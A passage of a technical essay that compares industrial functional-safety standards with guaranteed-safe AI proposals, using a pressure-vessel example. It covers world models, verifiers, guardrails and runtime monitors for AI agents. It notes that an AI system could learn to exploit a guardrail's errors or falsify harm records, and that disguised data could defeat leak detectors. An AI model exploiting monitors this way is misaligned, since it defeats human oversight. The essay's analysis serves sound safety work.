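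### Operating history and prior belief

Operating history supplies real demands, so none have to be invented. If 1,000 vessels run the same program, together they produce 200 demands a year and reach 2,301 in under 12 years. This works only if every site runs the same version and records every failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes strong industry lobbying to allow software that followed no standard in critical applications on the basis of its service history, and argues against allowing it. Redmill warns that a seemingly trivial difference between two applications can greatly affect safety. For instance, 1,000 vessels whose pressure rises at 0.2 bar per second would provide little evidence about a vessel where it rises twice as fast. For the third edition, IEC has revised its guidance on "proven in use" software, adding explanations and examples.

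Engineers can also combine tests with what they already believe about the program. Researchers at City University in London, Bishop among them, have developed conservative Bayesian methods for doing this. Suppose the engineers are 90 per cent sure, from the way the program was written and checked, that it contains no fault that could defeat the trip. For the other 10 per cent they assume the worst, which is that a faulty program fails with whatever probability $p$ leaves the highest expected chance of failure after $n$ successful tests. If $\theta$ is their prior confidence, that chance is at most

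$$\max_p \; \frac{(1-\theta)\,p\,(1-p)^n}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

With $\theta$ at 0.9, 20 successful demands bring the expected chance of failure below one in 500. With $\theta$ at 0.5 it takes about 140, and at 0.1 about 550. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2,301 above, which give 99 per cent confidence in a limit rather than an expected value, but they show that the number of demands needed depends heavily on prior confidence. That confidence comes from a judgement about how well the program was developed, and the critics had complained that development methods are only weakly linked to failure rates. The Bayesian calculation does at least make that judgement explicit, so a reviewer can dispute it.

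### What a proof covers

A test checks the program on a sample of inputs, whereas a formal proof covers all of them. For the vessel, engineers might prove that whenever the reading reaches 16 bar, whatever the earlier readings were, the program orders the valve to close within 0.5 seconds and keeps it closed until an operator resets it. A successful proof rules out every design fault that would make the program violate that statement. IEC 61508 recommends formal proof as one of several techniques, and Bishop would count it as a way to reduce the number of dangerous faults.

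In practice some faults remain. *Comparing reliability predictions with reality* (2025), another discussion on the mailing list, describes Tokeneer, an access-control system of about 10,000 lines that its developers tried to make free of bugs in a project with the US National Security Agency. Two bugs turned up later, compared with about 30 at the usual commercial rate for a program of that size. A proof can also rest on a mistaken assumption, for example about the compiler that translates the program into machine code.

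The proof removes the program's share of the failures, but not those caused by a blocked sensor or a rusted valve. It also takes the stated function as given. If the statement has 26 bar instead of 16, the engineers can prove just as rigorously that the program will let the vessel exceed its rating. In a fire under the vessel, a proved program would still only close the feed valve, which doesn't stop the pressure rising. Any proof that the verifier in guaranteed-safe AI produces will depend on its stated function in the same way.

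### Where machine learning fits into the standards

Everything so far assumes that people wrote the program and can read it. A neural network gets its behaviour from training on data, and an inspector usually can't interpret its millions of parameters. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report reprinted unaltered in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), sorts AI technology into three classes according to how far engineers can deal with this difficulty.

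Class I is technology that engineers can develop and review with existing functional safety standards, such as a simple linear formula whose parameters an engineer chose by hand. For class II, the existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. For class III, no such methods are known, so a technology could move from class III to class II as methods improve. One product can contain components of different classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may be class I while the trained network is class II or III.

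A second scale in the technical report describes what the AI is used for. The examples in the table apply it to the vessel.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, where it can make automated decisions | A network decides when to close the feed valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without such decisions | A network checks the pressure sensor for faults |
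| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A tool writes the trip logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, without such decisions | A tool suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A learned controller runs the compressor and changes the demand rate |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A separate computer forecasts gas sales |

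At level D, the existing standards are enough for any class. At the other levels, they are enough for class I, but class II needs additional requirements. According to the technical report, no adequate set of requirements is known for class III. The report also restricts levels A to C to systems that finish learning before installation. A network that kept learning in service would gradually move away from its tested behaviour.

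The third edition of IEC 61508 adopts this scheme. The draft of Part 1 applies the standard to class I software, and to class II software only in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft of Part 3 is less clear, because its scope statement lists classes II and III together and doesn't repeat that condition.

TS 22440 is unfinished. *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN, describes the first part of TS 22440 as requirements for use with the existing functional safety standards. The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows that comments on a committee draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed in April 2026. In October, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) still cited TS 22440 as a committee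 draft. If the new IEC 61508 appears in early 2027 as expected, it could refer developers of class II software to requirements that are not yet final.

A note in the draft of Part 1 allows engineers to apply SILs to the hardware that runs software of any class, including class III. This is reasonable, because the chips in an AI computer fail randomly like any others, at rates engineers can estimate. But it could easily mislead a buyer, because the computer's rating would mean only that it calculates the network's answer correctly, even when that answer is wrong. Suppose a network controls when the vessel's valve closes, and its computer fails on one demand in 10,000. If the network gives the wrong answer on one demand in 100, the two together fail on about 0.0101 of demands, which is already in the SIL 1 band before the sensor and the valve are counted.

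### What replaces the failure rate

Under TR 5469, developers consider how they collect data, how the system learns from it and how it produces outputs. For each stage, they choose desirable properties, find methods that achieve them and set acceptance criteria, possibly with thresholds such as a limit on estimated uncertainty. They then have to give an overall argument that the criteria are compatible with the ordinary principles for deciding what risk is acceptable. The required level of safety is the same whether or not a system uses AI.

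Much of the evidence concerns data. The test data needs to cover every dangerous scenario from the hazard analysis and its reasonable variations, with enough examples of each. The results should also stay the same when an input changes in ways a person would consider irrelevant.

Error rates do matter here, but according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, statistical tests can give only a confidence interval for the maximum error on a given distribution of inputs, not a hard upper bound. The result also holds only if the inputs in service are similar enough to those in the test. The emergency braking system, for example, should miss no more than one pedestrian in 10,000. If it recognises all the pedestrians in 30,000 independent test cases, its developers can have 95 per cent confidence that it meets the target for pedestrians like those. But if only 600 of the cases were at night, those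 600 alone are compatible with a night-time miss rate of one in 200. If a fifth of the pedestrians that the car meets are out at night, the overall miss rate could then be one in 1,000, ten times the target. The technical report suggests including more cases of rare but harmful events than would occur naturally, which would help here if the developers had identified darkness as a risk beforehand.

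For cars, ISO (2024) published ISO/PAS 8800, which is used with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that it extends the ISO 26262 development cycle by allocating AI-related safety requirements to the AI system. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers derive these requirements from sources that include the functional requirements, a definition of the possible inputs, safety analyses, and weaknesses found in operation. The result is again an argument, which ISO summarises as using the properties of the AI system to build a convincing claim that no unreasonable risk remains. ISO/PAS 8800 may soon change, since ISO (2026) lists proposals for a part on definitions and concepts and another on general requirements.

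Researchers have also proposed integrity levels specific to AI. In *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Diemert and colleagues combine a function's SIL with the complexity of the AI's task, and use the resulting level to select development and checking methods. Sensibly, a more complex task calls for more rigour at the same SIL. But the proposal has the weakness that Bishop found in the software SILs, because nobody has shown what failure rate the selected methods produce.

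More fundamentally, a learned component may have no specification to fail against. TR 5469 notes that the training data and the measure of error used in training take the place of a written description of behaviour. Safety integrity is defined as the probability that a system performs a required function, and here that function is only implicit in labelled examples. Requirements are also hard to change separately. Engineers can lower the vessel's trip point from 16 bar to 15 and leave the other requirements alone, but adding training data to deal with one hazard may change the network's response to the other hazards.

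One way around this is to leave the safety function to conventional equipment. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* describes a plant where AI predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and shows operators the result, while an independent emergency shutdown system uses an ordinary logic unit. The paper assigns the AI to usage level D. Level C may fit better, because operators who respond to the predictions will presumably change how often the shutdown system has to act.

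The difference affects the integrity requirement. Suppose the vessel's owner lets a learned controller run the compressor and leaves the trip unchanged. If the new controller causes one demand a year instead of one every five years, the trip's target falls from 0.005 to 0.001. With half-yearly tests the trip achieves only 0.0029, and hardware failures alone would allow a rupture about every 34,000 years.

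## How guaranteed-safe AI proposals state a guarantee

A conventional trip works independently of a learned controller, so it can protect the vessel whatever the controller does to the compressor. Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI want a guarantee for the AI system itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the position paper that defined the approach, argues for a research programme and does not report on a working system. Its main argument is that testing can't support a strong claim of safety, because testers who find nothing dangerous may have looked in the wrong places. It notes that users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation.

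Under the paper's Definition 3.1, a guaranteed-safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that works out how far the system meets the safety specification, relative to the world model.

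The definition sets a condition for each component. The safety specification must encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on a probability. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the safety specification and, where feasible, should overstate what could happen rather than understate it.

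A guarantee about the physical world needs a world model. Without one, a verifier could show that a neural network signals the vessel's feed valve to close whenever the sensor reads 16 bar, but not that the pressure then stays below 20 bar.

### The formal definition

An appendix restates this as Definition B.1. Suppose a neural network replaces the program in the vessel's logic unit and decides when to close the feed valve. The symbols in the definition then have the following meanings.

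| Symbol | Meaning | At the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | States of the world | Pressure, valve position, condition of the equipment |
| $A$ | Actions available to the AI system | Leave the valve open, or order it to close |
| $O$ | Observations | Sensor readings |
| $\pi$ | Policy, the AI system's rule for choosing actions | The neural network |
| $m$ | World model | How the pressure and the equipment behave |
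| $\psi$ | Safety specification | The valve closes within 10 seconds of the pressure reaching 16 bar |
| $V_\psi$ | Verifier | A program that works out how likely this is |

The last four are functions:

$$\pi : (O \times A)^* \times O \to \Delta(A) \qquad\quad m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S))$$

$$\psi : \Pi \times M \to [0,1] \qquad\quad V_\psi : \Pi \times M \to \mathcal{P}([0,1])$$

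The asterisk means "any number of", so the policy takes as input the whole history of readings and commands, followed by the latest reading. $\Delta(A)$ is the set of probability distributions over actions, used because an AI system may choose partly at random. $\Pi$ is the set of all policies, and $M$ is the set of all world models.

The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next reading. The symbol $\mathcal{P}$ indicates a set, which is needed because nobody can give a probability for some uncertainties. Engineers might know only that the sensor or valve fails on between 0.2 and 0.4 per cent of demands (all the vessel's numbers are illustrative). Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the same treatment for people, who are hard to model both accurately and intelligibly. The world model can include everything an operator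 might do, and the verifier then has to check the safety specification against each possibility.

The safety specification assigns a single number between 0 and 1 to each combination of policy and world model. The definition does not specify what this number means. For the vessel, it could be the probability that the valve closes in time on a demand, in the worst case that the world model allows. This probability would be 0.996 if the network never made a mistake. The scale needs a maximum because, according to the paper, it must be possible to satisfy a safety specification completely, so that the AI system is not driven to keep optimising. "Keep the pressure below 20 bar" meets this condition, but "keep the pressure as far below 20 bar as you can", with no limit set, would not.

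The verifier returns a set of numbers because it may not be able to determine the exact value. If it can show that the network makes mistakes on at most 0.05 per cent of demands, it returns the range from 0.9955 to 0.996. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's result lies entirely within the permissible set, which for the vessel's target would run from 0.995 to 1. If a weaker verifier could only show that the network makes mistakes on at most 0.2 per cent of demands, the range would extend down to 0.994. The same system would then not qualify, even though its true value might well be above 0.995.

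A footnote allows a verifier to run indefinitely and produce increasingly accurate estimates. As printed, however, its condition makes each later range contain the earlier ones, so the estimates could only get looser. The inclusion sign is presumably reversed.

### Proofs, bounds and estimates

The strongest guarantee in the paper is a formal proof that, relative to the world model, the system meets the safety specification for all inputs. For the vessel's network, this might be a proof that it orders the valve to close in time on every demand, provided the sensor works. A weaker but often more realistic guarantee is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, which means the true probability, relative to the world model, is never higher than the bound. The weakest acceptable form is an estimate of such a bound that converges on the right value with more computation.

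A bound on a failure rate and an estimate of it can look the same in a report. If the network fails on one demand in 1,000, an estimate from randomly simulated demands will eventually converge on that rate, but there is a 37 per cent chance that the first 1,000 demands produce no failures and the estimate is still zero. A sound bound might be 0.002, twice the true rate, but engineers could rely on it as soon as they had it.

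Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that people can compare systems |
| 3 | Runs randomised tests generated from templates |
| 4 | Searches automatically for inputs that cause failures, guided by the system's responses |
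| 5 | Does the same, guided by the system's internal states as well |
| 6 | Uses probabilistic inference that would cover every possible input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | Adds a search that covers the likeliest problems first |
| 8 | Adds a formula for how much it has left uncovered when it stops |
| 9 | Gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

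"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls for verification at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. Levels 6 and 7 are harder to place, because they provide the kind of converging estimate that Definition 3.1 accepts, but no one knows at any given moment how far the estimate is from the value it converges to. Level 10 adds less than it seems to because, as the paper notes, people don't need to understand a formal proof if they can trust the program that checks it, and such a program needs only a few hundred lines of code.

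The paper has similar scales for world models, from 0 to 5, and for safety specifications, from 0 to 7. A world model of the vessel would be at level 3 if human experts had fully audited it. A hand-written safety specification for a limited property, such as closing a valve, would also be at level 3 on its own scale. A level 7 specification would encode everything that people might want in every context.

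### A time limit and a probability in one formula

Dalrymple and colleagues don't prescribe a language for safety specifications. One that they suggest is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994 for reasoning about time and reliability together. A PCTL formula describes a system that moves from state to state in separate steps, with a known probability for each move. With steps of one second, the vessel's requirement is

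$$\mathrm{P}_{\ge 1}\Big[\,\mathrm{G}\,\big(\textit{high} \Rightarrow \mathrm{P}_{\ge 0.995}\big[\,\mathrm{F}^{\le 10}\,\textit{closed}\,\big]\big)\Big]$$

Here *high* is true only at the moment the pressure reaches 16 bar, and *closed* is true when the valve is shut. $\mathrm{F}^{\le 10}$ means "at some point within the next 10 steps", and $\mathrm{P}_{\ge 0.995}$ requires the probability of this to be at least 0.995. $\mathrm{G}$ means "at every step", and the outer $\mathrm{P}_{\ge 1}$ requires the whole condition to hold with probability 1. The full formula means that whenever the pressure reaches 16 bar, the valve closes within 10 seconds with probability at least 0.995.

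To check the inner part, a program works backwards from the deadline. Let $x_k(s)$ be the probability that the valve is closed within $k$ steps, starting from state $s$. This is 1 if the valve is already closed, and 0 if the valve is open and no steps remain. Otherwise it is

$$x_k(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,x_{k-1}(s')$$

where $P(s,s')$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ in one step.

With half-yearly tests, the trip's equipment has a 0.0029 chance of failing on a demand. When it works, it closes the valve in 7.5 seconds, which rounds up to 8 steps. Ignoring any mistakes by the network, $x_{10}$ is 0.9971 when the pressure reaches 16 bar, so the formula is true. The formula would be false if the deadline were 7 steps, because $x_7$ would be 0, or if the deadline were unchanged but the required probability were 0.999.

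The formula can easily be stricter than intended, because its inner condition must hold in every state where the pressure has just reached 16 bar. If the model's states record whether the valve has already stuck, in some of them the valve has no chance of closing, and the formula is false however rarely valves stick. For the requirement to apply to the average over all demands, the engineer must build the model so that whether the valve is stuck is determined randomly only after the demand has begun. Ordinary PCTL also assumes that every probability is known, so a world model that returns sets of distributions needs an extended version that checks the worst case.

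Definition B.1 allows two ways of using such a formula. The safety specification can return 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false, with 1 as the only permissible value. Alternatively, it can return the probability, here 0.9971, with 0.995 as the lower end of the permissible set. The number that limits the risk can therefore be inside the safety specification or outside it.

### Eight applications without numbers

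Dalrymple and colleagues outline eight applications, each with a problem, a safety specification, a world model and an AI system.

| Application | What the safety specification requires |
|---|---|
| Translating code | The same behaviour as the original program, without certain classes of vulnerability |
| Self-driving cars | A ranked "rulebook" of driving rules, and a smaller core specification for a backup system |
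| Household robots | Varied chores, adapted to the person's needs, with no harm to people |
| Medical diagnosis | Precise diagnoses and effective recommendations for treatment |
| Managing a computing centre | Efficient allocation, legal compliance and security |
| Replacing old software | The intended function, without bugs or vulnerabilities |
| Screening orders for DNA and similar molecules | Refusal of sequences that could help to make pathogens or toxins, and acceptance of beneficial ones |
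| Stabilising the climate | A stable climate and a healthy ecosystem |

None of the eight contains a probability, a failure rate or a time limit. The screening example comes closest, because its AI system has to verify that the risk of harmful use stays below a "conservatively specified bound", but the paper doesn't give the bound a value. The omission hardly matters for code translation, since a translated program either behaves like the original or doesn't. But no realistic world model would show that a household robot carrying hot soup never hurts anyone, so somebody would have to choose an acceptable probability.

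Whoever writes the safety specification would also have to define harm. In another appendix, the paper suggests that an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better one. The writer would still have to choose the default, and Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition only a starting point.

The missing numbers are consistent with Definition 3.1, under which society sets the risk criteria. The paper mentions, for example, a societal risk curve, which limits how often harmful events of each size may happen in a year. Dalrymple and colleagues expect explicit criteria and assumptions to make democratic oversight easier, because regulators and the public can challenge them. This seems right, but only if somebody writes the numbers down, and the examples offer little guidance on how to choose them.

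### Monitoring and backup

Any guarantee is relative to the world model, so Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the AI system in operation for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and the monitor can disable the AI system if they appear. Switching it off may be dangerous, for example in a moving car, so they also want a trustworthy backup system that can bring the equipment to a safe state. In their self-driving example, the backup has a smaller safety specification and relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings, and a car may have several levels of backup.

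Suppose the vessel's world model assumes that the pressure never rises faster than 0.2 bar per second, and the monitor measures 0.3 bar per second at 14 bar. The monitor can then hand control to a conventional logic unit that starts closing the valve immediately, instead of waiting for the network to act at 16 bar. Even if the valve takes the full 10 seconds to close, the pressure peaks at 17 bar.

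Operators can also limit how long a guarantee has to last. They might approve an AI system for one day at a time and switch it to a safe mode if the verifier hasn't approved it again by the end of the day. This makes verification easier, because the verifier has to check only one day's consequences.

### Bounding harm when the right theory is unknown

A verifier that uses a single world model depends on someone having chosen the right one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts from several competing theories of the world and bounds the probability of harm without knowing which theory is true. A guardrail could calculate this bound for each action an AI system proposes and reject the action if the bound is too high. Developers don't have to define harm explicitly, but they need data that carries information about it.

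Each theory has a prior probability, which the data raise or lower to a posterior probability. In the illustrative table below, a guardrail at the vessel determines whether the compressor is allowed to run for another minute.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The control system is working | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| The control system is drifting | 0.26 | 0.004 | 0.0010 |
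| The control system has failed | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.0080 |

Averaging over the theories gives a probability of harm of 0.0097. If the control system has failed, the true probability is 0.2, about 20 times as high. If the guardrail always used the most pessimistic theory, the AI system would do nothing, because for almost any action somebody can think of a theory under which it is dangerous.

In the simpler of their bounds, Bengio and colleagues choose the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. For the vessel, this is the theory that the control system has failed, and the bound is 0.2. In symbols,

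$$P(H = 1 \mid x, \tau^*, D) \le P(H = 1 \mid x, \tilde\tau, D)$$

where $H = 1$ means that harm occurs, $x$ is the situation and the proposed action, $D$ is the data so far, $\tau^*$ is the true theory and $\tilde\tau$ is the cautious theory with the largest product. The inequality holds once there is enough data. It assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the theories are all different and can be listed one by one, and that the true theory is among them with a prior above zero. The proof shows that some amount of data is enough, but not how much.

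Independent observations are unrealistic for an AI system that affects what it later observes. To do without that assumption, Bengio and colleagues list the theories from most to least plausible. They keep each theory whose posterior probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined total for that theory and all those above it. Let $I^\alpha$ be the set of theories they keep. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, where $P(\tau^*)$ is the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

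$$P(H_t = 1 \mid x_t, \tau^*, D_t) \le \max_{\tau \in I^\alpha} P(H_t = 1 \mid x_t, \tau, D_t)$$

at every time $t$ and for every proposed action.

With $\alpha$ at 0.02, all three theories about the vessel stay in the set and the bound is 0.2. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, the theory that the control system has failed drops out and the bound falls to 0.004. This is lower than the simple average, so a badly chosen $\alpha$ can make the guardrail less cautious than averaging would. The condition on $\alpha$ is meant to prevent this, but it depends on the prior of the true theory, and nobody knows which theory is true. If engineers want 95 per cent confidence and assume that the true theory had a prior of at least 0.1, $\alpha$ must be below 0.005. The guarantee then contains two probabilities: 95 per cent confidence that the chance of harm is at most 0.2.

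Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. The average reward from each lever depended on a hidden pattern, and any reward above a certain size made the machine explode, so pursuing reward conflicted with safety. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns for each guardrail. With a small $\alpha$, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and the machine often exploded. Values in between did about as well as averaging. There were 1,024 possible patterns, all equally likely at the start, so guaranteeing safety with 95 per cent confidence would have required an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, which would have made the guardrail close to useless in this game.

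Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted actions with up to a 10 per cent chance of harm. If each action has a 10 per cent chance of causing an explosion, 25 actions in a row have a 93 per cent chance of causing at least one. Limiting the risk of a whole run therefore requires a much lower limit for each action.

Bengio and colleagues also list practical problems they have not solved. Computing posterior probabilities for realistic theories takes a great deal of computation. A neural network could approximate them, but it would make errors, and the AI system proposing the actions might learn to exploit those errors. Another problem is that the data cannot distinguish a theory about harm from a theory about recorded harm as long as the records are accurate. A small $\alpha$ helps because it tends to keep both theories in the set, so the guardrail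 can still reject an action that would falsify the records.

### An agent with fallible detectors

An AI agent that handles office files might send a confidential document to an outside supplier. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, bound the probability of such a policy violation when the tools that detect or remove confidential data sometimes fail. A monitor intercepts each command before it runs, calculates the bound, and blocks the command if the bound is above a threshold.

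In their example, an agent redacts file A, combines the result with file B and sends the combined file to a supplier. A detector gives a 0.9 probability that A is sensitive and 0.2 that B is, and the redaction tool fails one time in ten. The combined file is sensitive if B is sensitive, or if A is sensitive and the redaction fails. If all these events are independent, the probability of a leak is

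$$0.09 + 0.2 - 0.09 \times 0.2 = 0.272$$

where 0.09 is $0.9 \times 0.1$. But the events may be related. The redaction tool might fail on exactly the kind of data that A contains, and these failures might happen only when B is harmless. In that worst case the probability is $0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3$. A monitor with a threshold of 30 per cent blocks the command if it uses the worst case, but lets it through if it assumes independence.

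To find the worst case exactly, a computer has to consider every combination of true and false facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each added fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore solve an easier problem that tracks only the probabilities of single facts and of pairs. They prove that its answer is never below the exact worst case, so the approximation may block a harmless command but never lets through one that the exact calculation would block. The bound is sound if the error rates of the detectors and other tools, which come from tests, are right. For instance, if a redaction tool has not failed in 300 trials, its error rate is at most 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

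The next table gives the results for sequences of terminal commands from a benchmark called Intercode, with a threshold of 50 per cent.

| Method | Violations it blocked | Blocks that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 100% | 100% |
| Praline, an earlier worst-case method | 100% | 97.9% |
| Simulation that assumes independence | 70.2% | 100% |
| Detectors that answer only yes or no | 70.2% | 100% |

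The new method took 0.22 seconds on average, and Praline took about 1 second. On a second set of agent tasks, the new method took 0.3 seconds and Praline took 7.2, but the new method was slower on an analysis of cryptographic software.

The figure of 100 per cent for blocked violations is little evidence about real leaks. The experiment counted a command as a violation if its exact worst-case probability was above the threshold, and the proof already guarantees that the new method blocks every such command. Solko-Breslin and colleagues also generated the error rates at random instead of measuring real detectors. The column on justified blocks is more informative because it shows that the approximation caused no needless blocking in this experiment. The timings show that the approximation is fast enough for an agent to wait for it between commands.

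The method works less well for long tasks. If an agent combines 50 files, each with a 2 per cent chance of being sensitive, the worst-case probability that the result is sensitive is 100 per cent, compared with 64 per cent if the files were independent. The monitor also needs a rule for how each command passes on sensitive data, and nobody can write such rules in advance for programs that the agent writes during the task. The most questionable assumption is that attackers can't influence when the detectors fail. Solko-Breslin and colleagues state this assumption and leave its validation to others, but an attacker who disguises confidential text to get it past a detector would invalidate the bound.

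### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has spent more than two years trying to turn guaranteed-safe AI into working tools, through a programme with a budget of £59 million (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). The original plan, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let an AI agent act only within agreed limits. The gatekeeper would have to prove that the agent met its specification, for example a "quantitative upper bound on the probability of significantly unsafe consequences of its actions".

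Dalrymple gives the claims to prove a general form: if condition $A$ holds at time $t_0$, then the probability that condition $B$ holds at time $t_1$ lies within a given range. For the vessel, if the pressure reaches 16 bar at $t_0$, the valve is closed 10 seconds later with a probability between 0.995 and 1. Another of the plan's examples limits the probability that an AI controller injures somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Dalrymple accepted verifiers at levels 7 to 9 as evidence, so an estimate that only converged could be enough if the verifier also searched for the worst cases.

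The programme was meant to show all this working in areas such as electricity grids and supply chains. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) reported that nine teams would develop methods for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. Late that year, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that was to train verifiable AI systems and moved the £18 million for it into software tools. It later also dropped the planned second round of physical applications, although existing projects could finish.

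Ammann published a new plan for the *Safeguarded AI* programme in May 2026, after succeeding Dalrymple as programme director. Ammann says the plan changed because AI had advanced faster than expected and an early international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims for AI to produce code, control systems and scientific models with "quantitative guarantees of correctness and fail-safety". The main subject of the guarantee has changed from how an AI agent behaves to what AI produces.

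The new plan keeps much of the earlier wording about specifications. Specifications are still claims in probabilistic temporal logic, the family that includes PCTL, and Ammann's example is still an upper bound on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. For physical systems, the plan describes certifying the combined behaviour of a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller.

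ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. ARIA reviews cybersecurity proposals in quarterly batches. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists 31 October 2026 as the cut-off for one batch, with £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

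Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because formal proof already has a track record there. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. But a proof that a program is correct usually contains no probability, so these projects can succeed without anyone deciding how much risk is acceptable. Ammann hopes to move on to physical systems as the tools mature, where somebody would have to choose a figure like the vessel's 0.995.

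## Whether guaranteed-safe AI keeps function and integrity apart

The standards separate functional from integrity requirements so that people can change and check each independently. Whether guaranteed-safe AI allows this depends on where people put the numerical risk limit and on whether the safety specification describes an action or an outcome. As before, all the vessel's numbers are illustrative.

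### Guarantees that split cleanly

The vessel's PCTL formula keeps function and integrity apart. It requires the valve to close within 10 seconds of the pressure reaching 16 bar, with probability at least 0.995. Changing 10 to 8 alters the functional requirement, and changing 0.995 to 0.999 alters the integrity requirement.

Function and integrity are separated even more cleanly if the safety specification returns the probability and the permissible set contains the limit. The vessel in a remote compound, where one failure in 20 demands was acceptable, could then share a safety specification with the original vessel. Only the permissible sets would differ, starting at 0.95 for the remote vessel and 0.995 for the original. The standards keep function and integrity apart largely for this reason.

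Both traditions also derive the number from tolerable risk. Dalrymple and colleagues start from society's risk thresholds, and the vessel's owner started from one rupture in 100,000 years.

Both also attach the requirement to a complete action. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can define safety for a self-driving car as a whole even though nobody can write down what correct object detection is. HSE likewise wants a SIL confirmed for the whole safety function, whatever the supplier says about the sensor.

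### Guarantees that run the parts together

The position paper's two definitions put the tolerable risk in different places. In Definition 3.1, the safety specification encodes society's risk criteria, so it includes the tolerable risk as well as the description of behaviour. In Definition B.1, the formal version, the permissible set determines what is acceptable, and that set is outside the specification.

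This matters when a system fails. Suppose the vessel's safety specification returns only 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable. It would return 0 if the deadline were 7 seconds or if the required probability were 0.999. The plant would need a faster valve in the first case and more redundancy in the second, but an auditor who sees only the 0 can't tell which.

Careful drafting would fix that, but a bound on harm is harder to fix because it specifies an outcome and no action. In the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose, the safety specification is a single yes-or-no variable, harm. A requirement that the vessel harm somebody less than once in 100,000 years includes no trip point, response time or safe state, so nobody could use it to order a valve.

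A bound on harm plays the same role as the tolerable risk set at the start of a hazard study, before any safety functions exist. At a plant, people then choose the safety functions and write them down, each with a test that the equipment could fail. An AI system given a bound on harm instead finds its own way to stay within it, so there may be no written function to test.

The safety specification can also mix safety with usefulness. According to a footnote in the position paper, "safety" covers the most important specifications of correct behaviour in general. So the household robot's safety specification includes cleaning rooms as well as not hurting people, and the computing centre's includes efficient allocation. A single probability of meeting such a specification would not distinguish failing to clean a room from injuring a person.

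Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests separating the goal an AI system has to reach from the states it has to avoid. The vessel's controller would have to keep customers supplied with gas while never letting the pressure pass 20 bar. Ammann calls the goal the functional or performance specification, which is easy to confuse with the standards' functional requirements. Supplying gas is the ordinary control system's job. The trip's functional and integrity requirements both concern the states to avoid, and Ammann's separation doesn't distinguish between them.

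### What each number measures

PFDavg measures how often a device fails at a fixed task. The trip's PFDavg of 0.005 doesn't measure how likely a rupture is. The hazard study connects the two using the demand rate and the relief valve's chance of failure. If demands are twice as frequent as the study assumed, the plant is less safe than its owner thought, but the PFDavg is still correct.

A guaranteed bound on ruptures would require a world model that includes all of these factors, along with the behaviour of the gas and the steel, so the hazard study would become part of the guarantee.

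The advantage of this is that the bound tests whether the function is adequate, which PFDavg never does. If the world model includes the fires that cause one demand in 50, the verifier will find that, with half-yearly tests, the vessel ruptures about once in 22,000 years, and the system will fail its guarantee. The same trip would pass under a conventional safety requirements specification, because the valve closes on time. However, the bound can only test the function against hazards that somebody put in the world model.

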